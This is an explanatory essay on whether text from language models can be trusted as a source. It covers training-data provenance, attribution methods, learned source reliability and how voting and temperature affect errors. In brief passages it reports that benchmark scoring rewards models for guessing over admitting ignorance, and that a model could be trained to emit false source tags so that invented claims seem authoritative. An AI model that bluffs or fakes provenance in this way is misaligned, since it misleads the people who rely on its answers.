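# Can AI-Generated Text Be Trusted as a Source When Its Training Data Are Biased or Unknown?

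## What does it mean to use a language model as a source?

A language model is a computer program that generates text one small piece at a time, following statistical patterns learned from a very large collection of human writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People ask them questions they would once have taken to an encyclopaedia, a librarian or a search engine, such as the date of an event, the dosage of a drug or the outcome of a court case. A person uses the model as a source when they believe an answer because the model gave it, or repeat it to someone else on that basis.

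In ordinary use, a "source" can be a book, the person who wrote it or the house that published it, and a reader's confidence may rest on any of these. Few travellers could name the author of a railway timetable, but they trust it because the railway company is responsible for it. A language model does not fit these categories well. The company that trained it is known, but nobody there reads an answer before the user does, and the many millions of people whose writing was used in training did not write that answer.

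### What readers ask of a source

Journalists have put some of the usual expectations of a source into rules. Under the Society of Professional Journalists' *Code of Ethics*, reporters take responsibility for the accuracy of their work, use original sources where they can, correct a story for as long as it is in circulation, and identify their sources so that the public can judge their reliability and motives. A reader ordinarily wants a named author, a track record, a way to trace a claim to its evidence, and someone who answers for mistakes.

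These things matter most to a reader who cannot judge the claim directly. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considered a layperson facing two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence that might help: the arguments each expert offers, agreement from other experts, credentials and similar appraisals, signs of interest or bias, and past performance. He compared the layperson to a juror, who did not see the crime but can still find out whether a witness was at the scene and how good the witness's eyesight is.

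Some items on the list work better than others for judging a language model. Credentials don't apply, and the University of Utah's *Evaluating Information*, which runs AI output through a standard library checklist, notes under "authority" that AI has none. Because students cannot assess the author of AI text, Kalamazoo College's *AI Toolkit* advises them to treat it as they would an article that gives no sources. Past performance is more useful, because anyone can ask a model questions with known answers and count the mistakes. Arguments are also more useful when the reader can follow them. Agreement between two models is harder to evaluate, for reasons that depend on how developers make them.

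### How a model comes to produce a sentence

Most large developers do not publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI does, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole construction of one of its model families. The team began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They filtered out spam, adult content, documents of unusual length and languages other than English, then removed duplicates, which left 9.7 billion documents. They then added academic papers, computer code, mathematics and encyclopaedias, and sampled from the whole to produce a training corpus of 5.93 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). Common Crawl supplied 76.1% of the tokens, while Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supplied 0.04%.

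Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The model's probability for a whole text of tokens x₁, x₂, … xₙ is the product p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁), and training lowers the average of −log p across the corpus. The formula has no term for truth, so training makes a false sentence in the corpus more probable in the same way as a true one. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that this kind of training leads to some errors even when every training document is correct.

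Post-training comes later and shapes how the model answers. For Olmo 3, developers supplied worked examples of good responses, then pairs of better and worse responses, then rewards for outputs that passed a check. This took about 9 days on the institute's cluster, compared with about 47 for everything before it. Post-training can teach a model to admit ignorance or to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests of language models award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a developer who optimises for those tests rewards guessing.

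When someone asks a question, the model computes probabilities for the next token. The program picks one, usually by a random draw that favours likelier tokens, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. This is called sampling, and it means that the same question can get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

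Those were answers from memory, which a model produces from its weights alone. For an answer from retrieval, a search first adds documents to the model's input, and the model can use them when it writes its answer.

### One date, from web page to answer

A small factual question shows what happens to authorship along the way. When was the University of Pennsylvania founded?

Gladney (2025), in *Seal University of Pennsylvania 1755*, a short page for the Penn & Slavery Project, traces how the university's official founding date changed. The institution began teaching as an academy in 1751 and received its charter as a college in 1755. Its first seal carried the year 1750. For more than a century the official date was 1749, and the university held its centennial in 1849. In 1899 the trustees voted for 1740, when work began on a building that later became the first campus. The new date made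 Penn older than Princeton, which was chartered in 1746.

Websites accordingly differ on the founding date. On its history page, the University of Pennsylvania dates its founding to 1740, when a plan emerged for a charity school, and adds that the project then sat unfinished for a decade. *A Brief History of the University of Pennsylvania* (Friedman, 1996), a student essay on the university archives' site, opens with Benjamin Franklin's proposal of autumn 1749. An entry in the online database LittleSis, *Benjamin Franklin has/had a position (Founder) at University of Pennsylvania*, also gives 1749, but as the year the academy opened, which is two years too early. Somebody is responsible for each of these pages, and a reader who knows who it is can ask why a university would prefer the earliest date available, or where the database got its opening year.

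If a developer puts all these pages through the steps that Ettinger and colleagues describe, text extraction keeps the words and discards the rest of each page. When several sites carry copies that differ only in a header or footer, the pipeline keeps the most recently crawled copy, which may not be the original. Another step removes most of the repeats of passages of 500 bytes or more that recur across the collection, including headers and the footers where pages often name their publisher.

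A program then scores each document for quality. Its examples of quality came largely from collections of chatbot conversations and a set of plain-language explanations, so a high score means that a document resembles those, not that it is accurate. The pipeline can repeat the best-scoring web pages up to seven times in the corpus, and it discards many of the worst. A fluent paragraph about 1740 could therefore appear several times while a dry archival note on the 1751 opening disappears. Olmo 3 also had a shorter training stage between pretraining and post-training, on 100 billion tokens, and 3% of that material was synthetic questions and answers based on Wikipedia. A sentence that a Wikipedia editor wrote about Penn might reappear there as a quiz item with no human author.

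Some authors' names do enter the corpus. Gladney's is at the foot of her page, so it could well be included with her text. But in pretraining, her name is another string of tokens to predict. The model may learn that it tends to appear near certain words. It does not store her page as a file labeled with her name. Each document shifts the weights a little, and later documents shift the same weights again. *Tracing the Data Trail*, a survey of the field by Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), states that model parameters do not link back to training data by default. What a model does retain about its sources, and whether outsiders can recover it, are separate research questions.

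In the last step, the model draws the next word at random according to the probabilities it has computed. Suppose that after the words "The University of Pennsylvania was founded in" it gives 1740 a probability of 70% and 1749 a probability of 20%, with the rest spread over other years. (These figures are invented.) Most readers will then get 1740, and about one in five will get 1749. Neither group is reading what Penn, Friedman or Gladney wrote. The wording of the question, the repetition of favoured documents and post-training all affect the probabilities, so the 70% isn't the share of web pages that give 1740. A question that mentions Franklin, for example, might well produce 1749 more often. Unless the answer also mentions the vote of 1899, readers miss the most helpful piece of background.

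Something did begin in 1740, though it was not a university, so calling the date false would be too simple. *HALoGEN* (2025), a study that traced models' factual errors back to their pretraining data, sorts such errors into three types. In the first, the correct fact was in the data. In the second, the data contained an incorrect fact or one that loses its meaning out of context, and the 1740 date would fall under this type. In the third, neither was in the data. The first two can occur together, since a corpus may contain both accurate news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and conspiracy sites that put his birth in Kenya.

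### True, balanced, legitimately obtained

Penn's date loses its provenance in training, meaning the record of where data came from, who made them, and what others have done to them since. For most commercial models, the public has little of this information about the training data. Hohensinner and colleagues observe that major developers keep the origins of their data secret for business reasons. Even official disclosures are general. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) that Claude Opus 5 was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The company names Common Crawl but describes the sites its own crawler visited only by type, such as technical documentation, reference and mathematics sites. Nobody could tell from this whether Gladney's page was included.

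Complaints about training data often mix together three separate questions: whether the data are true, whether they favour some places, periods and opinions over others, and whether the developer obtained them lawfully and with the consent of the people who made them. A pirated medical textbook is as accurate as a purchased copy. A licensed newspaper archive can still reflect forty years of its owner's politics, and a thousand articles on European history may all be correct but contain nothing about Bolivia.

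Developers address these matters separately, if they address them at all. The crawler that collected academic papers for Olmo 3 obeyed robots.txt, the file where site owners list what crawlers should not access, and did not bypass paywalls. Those limits concern the legitimacy of the data. In a separate step, the developers weighted topics to improve test results. They raised the share of science and software and did not try to balance opposing views on disputed subjects. The form that Anthropic filled in covers licences, crawling, user data, opt-outs and the removal of illegal content, but it has no field for whether the data are true, so a developer could answer every question well and still have trained on false material.

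Errors in the data can also be random or systematic. If thirty people copy a telephone number from a blackboard, a few will get a digit wrong, but mostly different digits, so their errors are random. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high produces systematic error, or bias, because every reading is off by the same amount, and weighing oneself again does not help. In documents, bias includes shared slants and omissions as well as shared mistakes. A web page that misprints 1740 as 1470 has a random error. The many pages that repeat 1740 without explanation may all go back to one decision by one board of trustees with a rival in mind, and comparing the pages with each other would not reveal that. Comparing models has the same limitation. Common Crawl is in the training data of both Olmo 3 and Claude Opus 5, so when the two agree on a date, they may have learned it from the same pages.

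### Two opposed starting positions

One view is that text of unknown origin deserves no trust because a reader can't tell the good answers from the bad ones. Both have the same even tone, and the usual clues are missing. Someone can hold this view without thinking that models are usually wrong. Penn's founding date supports it. Anyone who learns why the trustees chose 1740 will treat the number differently, but an answer from memory may include no sign that there is more to learn.

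Taken strictly, though, the rule is too broad, since it would forbid trust in an unsigned road sign. It also relies heavily on disclosure, which may not give readers what they need. Anyone can inspect the Olmo 3 corpus, yet a person who gets "1740" from that model still cannot tell from that answer which pages it came from.

The opposite view is that only accuracy matters. Few people who use a pocket calculator could explain its circuits, but they are right to believe it because it gives correct results. Goldman's definition of an expert lends this view some support. He defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs in a field and the skill to reach true answers to new questions, and he does not require outsiders to know where those beliefs came from. If a model answers medical questions correctly more often than the available doctors do, patients need not worry about where its training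 data came from, though lawyers and historians might. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Evaluating AI sources* similarly advises students to evaluate the claim rather than the source and to ask who can verify it.

But the next step in that advice is to find the claim in another, trusted source, so the reader again relies on authors and publishers. A reader who skips that step relies on the model's general record, which comes from questions whose answers somebody already knew. Whether that record carries over to a different question depends partly on what the training data held about the new subject. Goldman, too, distinguished what makes someone an expert from how a layperson can recognise one, and he counted interests and biases as evidence for the layperson to use. Philosophers who write about trust disagree over how much of this a reader must be able to check. The model's record also depends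 on who decides which answers are correct. If a test counts 1740 as the correct founding date, it rewards a model for repeating the university's preferred version and marks it wrong for answering 1751, when the academy opened.

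## Does a model keep track of where it learned something, and can anyone else find out?

Someone who reads Gladney's page on the university seal may forget the details and still remember that the story of the 1899 vote came from a historical project about Penn. Ordinary pretraining gives a model little to build such a memory from. Documents arrive in mixed order, usually without their web addresses, and training treats them all as the same kind of example. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Tim Cook of Apple. The web holds biographies of him and the joke that he doesn't cook anymore, and a model trains on both in the same way.

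That leaves style and content. Biographies tend to have more dates and full sentences than jokes, and a model that picks up on such differences will predict the next token better. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this information a model represents internally. They ran 2,157 *Guardian* articles by 13 authors through models with 1.5 billion parameters (weights) and recorded the numbers that each layer computed. They then trained a small program, called a probe, to identify the author from those numbers. Using numbers from the later layers, the probe correctly identified the author of every test article.

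The probe only shows that a model registers the style of the text in its current input. Recalling which author's text it learned a date from earlier in training is a different ability, and the training objective does not directly reward it.

### Putting the labels back

Gao and colleagues tried a simple remedy, which they call metadata conditioning. For the first 90% of training, they put each document's web domain (such as en.wikipedia.org) on a line above its text. The model could use the domain to predict the text but did not have to predict the domain itself. For the last 10%, they left the domains out, because models trained with domains throughout performed worse when the domains were missing.

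They tried it on models with 600 million, 1.6 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and the average score rose at every size. After training on 160 billion tokens, the 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 across ten standard tests. An ordinary model of the same size averaged 55.7 and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. The gain is modest and the team trained each model only once, but similar gains on two other web corpora make luck a less likely explanation.

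Putting a web address in front of a question changed how well the model answered. On a test of common sense, the 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% after the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% after that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses that sounded right for the task also helped, but they barely changed an ordinary model's average across ten tests, which went from 55.7 to 55.8.

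Gao and colleagues also tried replacing the website addresses with meaningless codes, and concluded that the label's main role is to group documents from the same source. The model learns what a group is usually like from the documents in it, rather than from the website's reputation. If a site publishes confident nonsense, including its address should make the model more likely to produce confident nonsense, because the label doesn't identify it as nonsense.

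Fan and colleagues tested which parts of the address helped. With no address, their models averaged 46.7 on nine tests. The full address raised this to 47.7, the domain alone to 47.2, and the part after the domain, which often describes the page's topic, to 46.9. The "https" at the start did not help (46.6). Detail seems to matter, since a three-level quality score brought no improvement but a finer version of it raised the average to 47.3. With full addresses or fine scores, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training on 100 billion.

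All these tests measure general knowledge, language and common sense. Neither team tested whether its models could identify the source of a fact, so the addresses might have improved a model's score without enabling it to name any of the pages it learned from.

### Learning which source to follow

Grouping documents by source would matter more for trust if a model also learned to favour the groups that had proved reliable. Two experiments that circulated in 2023 produced this behaviour on a small scale using fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on an existing model.

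*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) gave famous people meaningless aliases. Some training texts linked an alias to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra, and others were questions and answers about the alias. Each linking statement began with one of two random six-character strings, which stood in for two sources. Statements with the reliable string always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the unreliable string never did. For example, the answers described "xyz" as a queen, which fits Cleopatra, but an unreliable statement might link "abc" to Socrates when the answers placed "abc" in the United Kingdom.

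The researchers then trained the model, the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia, on statements about new aliases, again with both strings but without questions or answers. Afterwards, it did better on questions about the new aliases whose statements carried the reliable string. Nothing in this later round rewarded the difference. The earlier round had changed how readily the model learned new statements from each source.

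Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) used a simpler design in *Taken out of context*. They invented 60 chatbots and two news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which described each chatbot differently. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no outlet attached, each matching one outlet's version. The researchers varied how often these descriptions matched TechNews, then asked the model, OpenAI's GPT-3, what the other 20 chatbots did.

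| How often TechNews matched the unlabelled descriptions | How often the model gave TechNews's version |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

So ordinary training can make a model follow the source with the better record, even though nobody tells it which source that is. But these experiments were very different from pretraining on the web. Every statement in them began with a clean label, whereas most pretraining documents have none. Berglund and colleagues tested only whether the model could repeat a description, and their early attempts to make it act on the more reliable description were inconclusive. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call their effect small and have no settled explanation for it. Contrary to their overall pattern, statements with a brand-new string worked better than those with the reliable string when they asked the model directly for the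 name behind an alias.

Both designs also treated a source as reliable if it agreed with other documents in the training data, even though those documents could be wrong. If many websites give 1740 as Penn's founding date, a site that repeats it would pass this test, and an archivist's page that gives 1751 would fail. Krasheninnikov and colleagues raise a similar worry about conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings, which can look well supported because they are widespread.

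Even a source that is usually right can mislead a model. In one variant, the reliable string was right for 95% of aliases and wrong for the rest. For the exceptions, the model tended to follow the string over the evidence in the questions and answers. It learned the reliable source's mistakes more readily than the unreliable source's correct statements.

The same researchers looked for a trace of the source in the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. With their standard word order, a probe could not identify which string had introduced an alias, or even detect whether the training data had defined the alias at all. It could when the alias came before the string. At least in this small setting, training can shift a model towards one source without leaving a trace that a probe can use to identify that source.

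### Asking the model where it learned something

A user can ask a model where it learned something, but the model answers that question from memory too, and it has no log of its training to check. If a user asks where it learned that Penn dates from 1740, the model might well name the university's website, since people expect to find such a date there. That could be correct, but the model might give the same answer if it had picked up the date from a quiz.

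Research on whether models can report on themselves is mixed. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes experiments in which models that had learned an unstated rule could sometimes state it, and others in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did so better than different models could. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) reached a less favourable result. It tested 21 open models on subjects such as grammar, where researchers can compare a model's answers about itself with its measured probabilities. In one set of tests that *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* reviews, a model's advantage in describing itself came largely from how similar the compared models were, rather than from self-knowledge.

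These experiments concern what a model does or knows, which researchers can check against its behaviour. Where it learned something is harder to determine, just as a person may know that they say "whilst" without knowing who they picked it up from.

### Resembling, supporting and causing

Methods for tracing a model's answer to its training data from outside the model are called training-data attribution. Their results are easy to misread because a document can resemble an answer, support it or cause the model to produce it, and none of these implies the others.

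A document can resemble a model's answer, support it, or help cause it. Suppose a model answers that the University of Pennsylvania was founded in 1740. A page of campus myths might list that exact sentence as false, so it resembles the answer without supporting it. The university's own history page supports the answer, even if no developer ever collected it. A document causes the answer if the model would have answered differently without it in the training data. An old newspaper item that mentions Penn and 1740 together, but not a founding, could help cause the answer.

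Someone checking the date needs support. A writer who wants to be paid for the use of their work may need evidence of cause.

### Matching the words

The most direct method is to search the training data for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for the Allen Institute's open models. For a 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 2, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

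The program first finds every stretch of the answer that appears word for word in the training data, extending each as far as the match holds. A sorted index makes this fast, much as alphabetical order makes it quick to find a word in a dictionary. Many of these stretches are stock phrases, so the program keeps only those that are long or contain uncommon words, about one for every twenty tokens of the answer. For each stretch, it fetches up to ten documents that contain it. It then merges overlapping matches and ranks the documents by BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that favours documents sharing many unusual words with the question and answer. For an average answer of 458 tokens, the search takes about four and a half seconds.

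In one of the team's examples, the model wrote that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The tool showed pages containing that phrase, and the user could open one, see its address and judge it like any other web page. The results are often only loosely relevant. On a human rater's scale from 0 to 3, the top-ranked documents averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

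Exact matching also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that once the names in a piece of code had changed, OLMoTrace performed much worse than a rival method on passages longer than 15 tokens. Each new name broke the match, and the remaining fragments were common to many documents. In prose, exact matching could similarly miss a page containing "dates its founding to 1740" when the model writes "was founded in 1740".

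### Estimating influence

To learn whether a page caused an answer, a developer could delete it, train the model again from the beginning and compare the two models. Nobody can afford to do this for each of several billion pages. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the outcome from the model that already exists. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a training document z on an answer z′ as

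I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the loss, the −log p that training lowers. The gradient ∇L(z) is a list of how much the loss on the document would change if each weight in the model moved slightly. ∇L(z′) is the same list for the answer. When the two lists point in similar directions, a training step that makes the document more probable also makes the answer more probable, and the score tends to be high. H⁻¹ adjusts for how the loss curves as the weights move, which determines how far removing one document would shift them. H has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with a billion weights it would have a billion billion entries, and researchers use approximations instead.

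The formula also assumes that training continued until no small change to the weights would lower the loss, but developers rarely train language models that far. Scores can also depend on chance features of a particular training run. The method considers one document at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of a group. If thirty pages give 1740, deleting any one of them may change almost nothing, so each could get a low score even though the thirty together determine the answer.

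Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made influence calculations workable for models of up to 52 billion parameters. They found that a document's influence on an answer fell almost to zero when the two put the key phrases in opposite orders.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to Cohere models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Scoring all the training data for a single question would have taken about as much computing as pretraining, so they used a sample of 5 million documents. For factual questions, such as the height of Mount Everest, they searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer and found it for 55% of questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. Some of the failures may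 have occurred only because the right page was not in the sample.

For simple mathematics problems, the answer almost never appeared in the influential documents, even when it was elsewhere in the sample. These documents often showed how to do that type of calculation, in formulas or code, and the same ones tended to matter for many problems of the same type. When a model works out the slope of a line, there may be no page that could reasonably be called the source of its answer.

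The training passages that state a fact can differ from those that lead a model to produce it. The clearest evidence is from a Google DeepMind paper, *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024). The researchers traced 5,415 facts through the 160 billion tokens on which they had trained an 8-billion-parameter model. Keyword search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while their own gradient-based method, TrackStar, was better at finding passages that made the correct answer more probable when they trained the finished model on them for one more step. Many of these passages did not contain the fact and only strengthened general expectations, for example about common names. The two kinds of result grew more alike as models and training data got larger, so the mismatch may be smaller in today's biggest systems.

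Sindlinger and colleagues ran a test closer to actual deletion. They trained one small model on Wikipedia and another on the same text minus the sentences that connected the two halves of a fact, such as Paris and France. They also removed many sentences that mentioned only one half. Of 3,221 facts with enough coverage in the corpus, the model trained on the full text had learned roughly 660. The model trained on the reduced text failed on 261 of these but still got about 400 right.

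Some of that result is probably an artefact, because the filter missed some wordings and the models only had to rank a fixed list of candidate answers. It is still consistent with the idea that a model can assemble a fact from scattered hints. If so, the fact may have no single source.

The team then tested whether influence functions could recover the deleted material for facts that did depend on it. At best, 35% of the ten top-ranked sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. In an analysis of the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one half and 19% mentioned both. Some were just fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The models were small by current standards, and the same methods did better on some points of grammar.

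Other evaluations disagree about how far to trust the technique. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that it performed poorly in most of their tests, and argued that a change in a model's weights may not change its behaviour. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that keyword search does better than gradient methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, adjusted a model to make its own answer more likely, and separately to make it less likely, then looked for the training documents whose probabilities changed most. They report better results than earlier methods but still describe the underlying problem as open.

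### Tests in which the source is known

Methods for tracing a model's answer to its source are hard to check on real web data because nobody knows the correct source. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, created known sources by generating 3,537 encyclopaedia articles about people, places and things that do not exist. They trained nine open models further on these articles, asked the models questions about them, and tested whether various methods could find the right article from the answer. They also included decoys, called anti-documents, which keep the subject, style and much of the wording of an article but omit or alter the facts that answer the questions. A method that only detects resemblance should mistake a decoy for the source.

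The best of eleven existing search methods put a correct article, or a paraphrase of it, in its top ten results 37.3% of the time on average. The team's own system, a small network trained to pair answers with documents, reached 52.2%. Its success rate was 77.2% for plain questions but 17.7% for roundabout ones, even though the article to be found was the same.

Even the good scores come from favourable conditions. The system had only a few thousand articles and their variants to choose from, and it had been trained on answers whose sources the team knew. The invented facts also appeared nowhere else, so the model could only have learned an answer from the documents that supported it. On the web, a page can support an answer that the model learned elsewhere. Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier therefore present a high rank as a lead for a human to inspect, not as proof of what caused the output.

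In *DebugLM*, Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to name the dataset behind an answer. They fine-tuned two models of about 8 billion parameters each, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, on five datasets, each with its own tag. The models learned to end an answer with the source dataset's tag when a special marker preceded the question. On new questions, Llama gave the right tag 95.9% of the time and Qwen 95.7%. The method also worked with finer divisions, including separate tags for 199 invented authors.

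A separate program with about a billion parameters, trained to sort finished answers by dataset, did slightly better, at about 98%. The datasets were apparently easy to tell apart, so a model could produce the correct tag by recognizing a familiar type of question, without any memory of training. Mo and colleagues tried to rule this out by having the models answer with a single letter. The tags remained accurate, while methods that compared the answer with the training text failed badly. But the model's input still contained the question, and a medical question strongly suggests the medical dataset.

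The tags also cover only the training that Mo and colleagues did themselves. Llama and Qwen had already been pretrained on far larger collections. If one of them answers a health question correctly, it may have learned the fact during pretraining, but the tag will still name the medical dataset. Mo and colleagues add that someone could deliberately train a model to produce false tags to make invented claims seem authoritative.

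### What outsiders can find out about a closed model

Someone who only has a chat window cannot use most of these methods. OLMoTrace requires the full training data, and influence functions require the weights as well. A developer has to add DebugLM's tags during training and cannot attach them to a finished model. Hohensinner and colleagues distinguish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can inspect, from closed-weight ones, but finding where a piece of training data changed a model also requires access to the data, which most large developers withhold. Disclosure laws could change this if they required enough detail.

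For a closed model such as Claude Opus 5, an outsider can search Common Crawl, which Anthropic names as one of its sources of training data. A page found there may support the model's answer, but finding it does not show that the page passed Anthropic's filters or that the answer depended on it. When a system retrieves documents and adds them to the model's input, users can see which documents the model had available, but not necessarily how it weighs them.

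Open data have limits too. Even the Allen Institute could only estimate whether Olmo 3 would give a different date without Gladney's page, unless it trained the model again.

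## When do errors in the training data cancel out, and when do they persist?

A model can be more reliable than most of the documents it learned from, and sometimes more reliable than all of them, when the documents contain different errors. When many of them contain the same error, the model usually learns it, and collecting more documents of the same kind doesn't help.

### The arithmetic of voting

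Suppose 101 writers answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, about 61 are right. That number typically varies by about five in either direction, so a majority of at least 51 is right about 98% of the time.

Copying reduces or eliminates this gain. If 100 of the writers copy the first, the majority is right 60% of the time, as often as that writer alone. If five independent writers each supply about a fifth of the answers, the majority is right 68% of the time. In both cases, a reader counting pages would still find 101, the same number as if all the writers were independent.

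Writers can also err together without copying, for example because they went to the same school. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), a study of how to combine language models, works out what happens when a common factor partly drives the voters' errors. As the number of voters grows, the chance that the majority is wrong approaches

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

Here α is each voter's chance of being right, ρ is the strength of the common factor (from 0 to 1), and Φ(x) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard bell curve falls below x. With α = 0.6 and ρ = 0.25, the majority is right only 69% of the time, even with an unlimited number of voters. At ρ = 1, it is right 60% of the time, the same as a single voter.

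Voting can also make the answer less accurate. If each of the 101 independent writers is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time. With more than two possible answers, though, the right one can win with a minority of the votes. If 30 writers correctly say that teaching at Penn began in 1751, their answer wins when the other 71 spread their guesses evenly over twenty other years, but loses if 40 of those 71 say 1749.

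### How low temperature acts like a vote

A model that gives the right answer a probability of 60% and a wrong one 40% will be right 60% of the time if the program samples from those probabilities as they stand. No vote has taken place. Developers can change this with a setting called temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, then divides by the total so that the results add up to 1:

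new pᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At T = 1, the probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4. At T = 0.5, the program squares them to get 0.36 and 0.16, then divides each by their sum to get about 0.69 and 0.31. At T = 0.1, the probabilities become about 0.98 and 0.02. As T approaches zero, the program becomes almost certain to pick the most probable token.

The formula applies equally to false answers. A false answer that starts at 60% rises to 69% at a temperature of 0.5. In the invented example from earlier, 1740 has a 70% probability as Penn's founding date and 1749 has 20%. If ten other years share the remaining 10% equally, a temperature of 0.5 raises 1740 to 92% and lowers 1749 to 8%. A reader who asks twice is then less likely to discover the second date.

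The comparison with an election is approximate, because a model's probabilities are not a count of pages and the program applies the temperature to one token at a time. As a result, the model can produce an answer with a standard wording more often than one that is more common in the training data but worded in many different ways.

### Models that beat their teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters on text transcripts of games from the website Lichess, without including the rules or the players' ratings. One model was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two played at a rating of about 1500, well above that of any player in their training data. They outperformed those players only at low temperatures.

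The paper also proves that a model sampling at T = 1 cannot do better than its best teacher, because it plays like an average of them all. The proof assumes, among other things, that the model learns perfectly and that every teacher is equally likely to supply the move in any position. Low temperature helps when most players would find a reasonable move and the rest blunder in different ways. In the model trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning from a given position by about two percentage points on average, and by much more in a few positions.

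The third model did not rise above a rating of 1500. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the players it learned from made moves that were too similar, and they found less variety in common positions as the rating limit rose. A 1000-rated player may resemble a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but the mistakes of 1500-rated players seem to have more in common. The researchers add that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find ideas that humans could not.

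This result is now mostly of historical interest in chess and programming, because developers can reward a winning move or a program that passes its tests, so the model no longer has to rely on imitation. But people can check a university's founding date only against documents, so the quality and independence of the documents still matter for facts of that kind.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied facts instead of chess. They built a fictional world of people, countries and occupations and simulated writers who each knew part of it. When a writer did not know a fact, the program filled in a random person or place of the right type. After training on 100 writers who were each right about 20% of the facts, a small model answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but only close to 20% at T = 1. The wrong answers were spread over many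 options, so the right answer could be the most common one even though most writers got it wrong.

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real misconceptions are rarely so scattered. In a second experiment, each writer knew only 1% or 10% of the world but wrote mainly about subjects they knew. With enough writers, the model became almost perfectly accurate. This works if experts write more about their subject than other people do. That may not hold for Penn, because pages that mention the founding date in passing probably outnumber those that discuss Penn's history. The simulated writers also still seem to have made random substitutions, so the experiment provides little evidence about an error that thousands of people repeat.

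A third experiment tested models on facts that no single writer knew but that followed from combining what two writers knew. A model with a billion parameters got 34% of these right, and over 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. Simple guessing strategies got 20%.

### Random errors and consistent ones

Voting explains how the most common answer can win. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested whether training itself favours the truth when true and false answers are equally common. Each of 5,000 mathematics problems appeared in the training data twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version, the errors were random. In another, they came from a false rule applied to every problem of the same type.

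Krestnikov then compared the probability of the correct solution with that of every wrong solution the error-making program could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(false))

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. A model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% against random errors, so it modestly favored the truth over them. It scored 48.8% against the consistent false rules, or 49.3% after correcting for the wrong solutions being slightly shorter, so it did not favor the truth over a consistent falsehood.

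Smaller models did not favor the correct solution on these problems, even against random errors. At 3.5 million parameters, the correct solution's share was 18.6%, partly because a model that small puts much of its probability on solutions that never appeared in training. On a second set of problems, models already favored the correct solution at 12 million parameters. In larger models, up to about 3 billion parameters, its share was 54% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against errors that followed a consistent rule.

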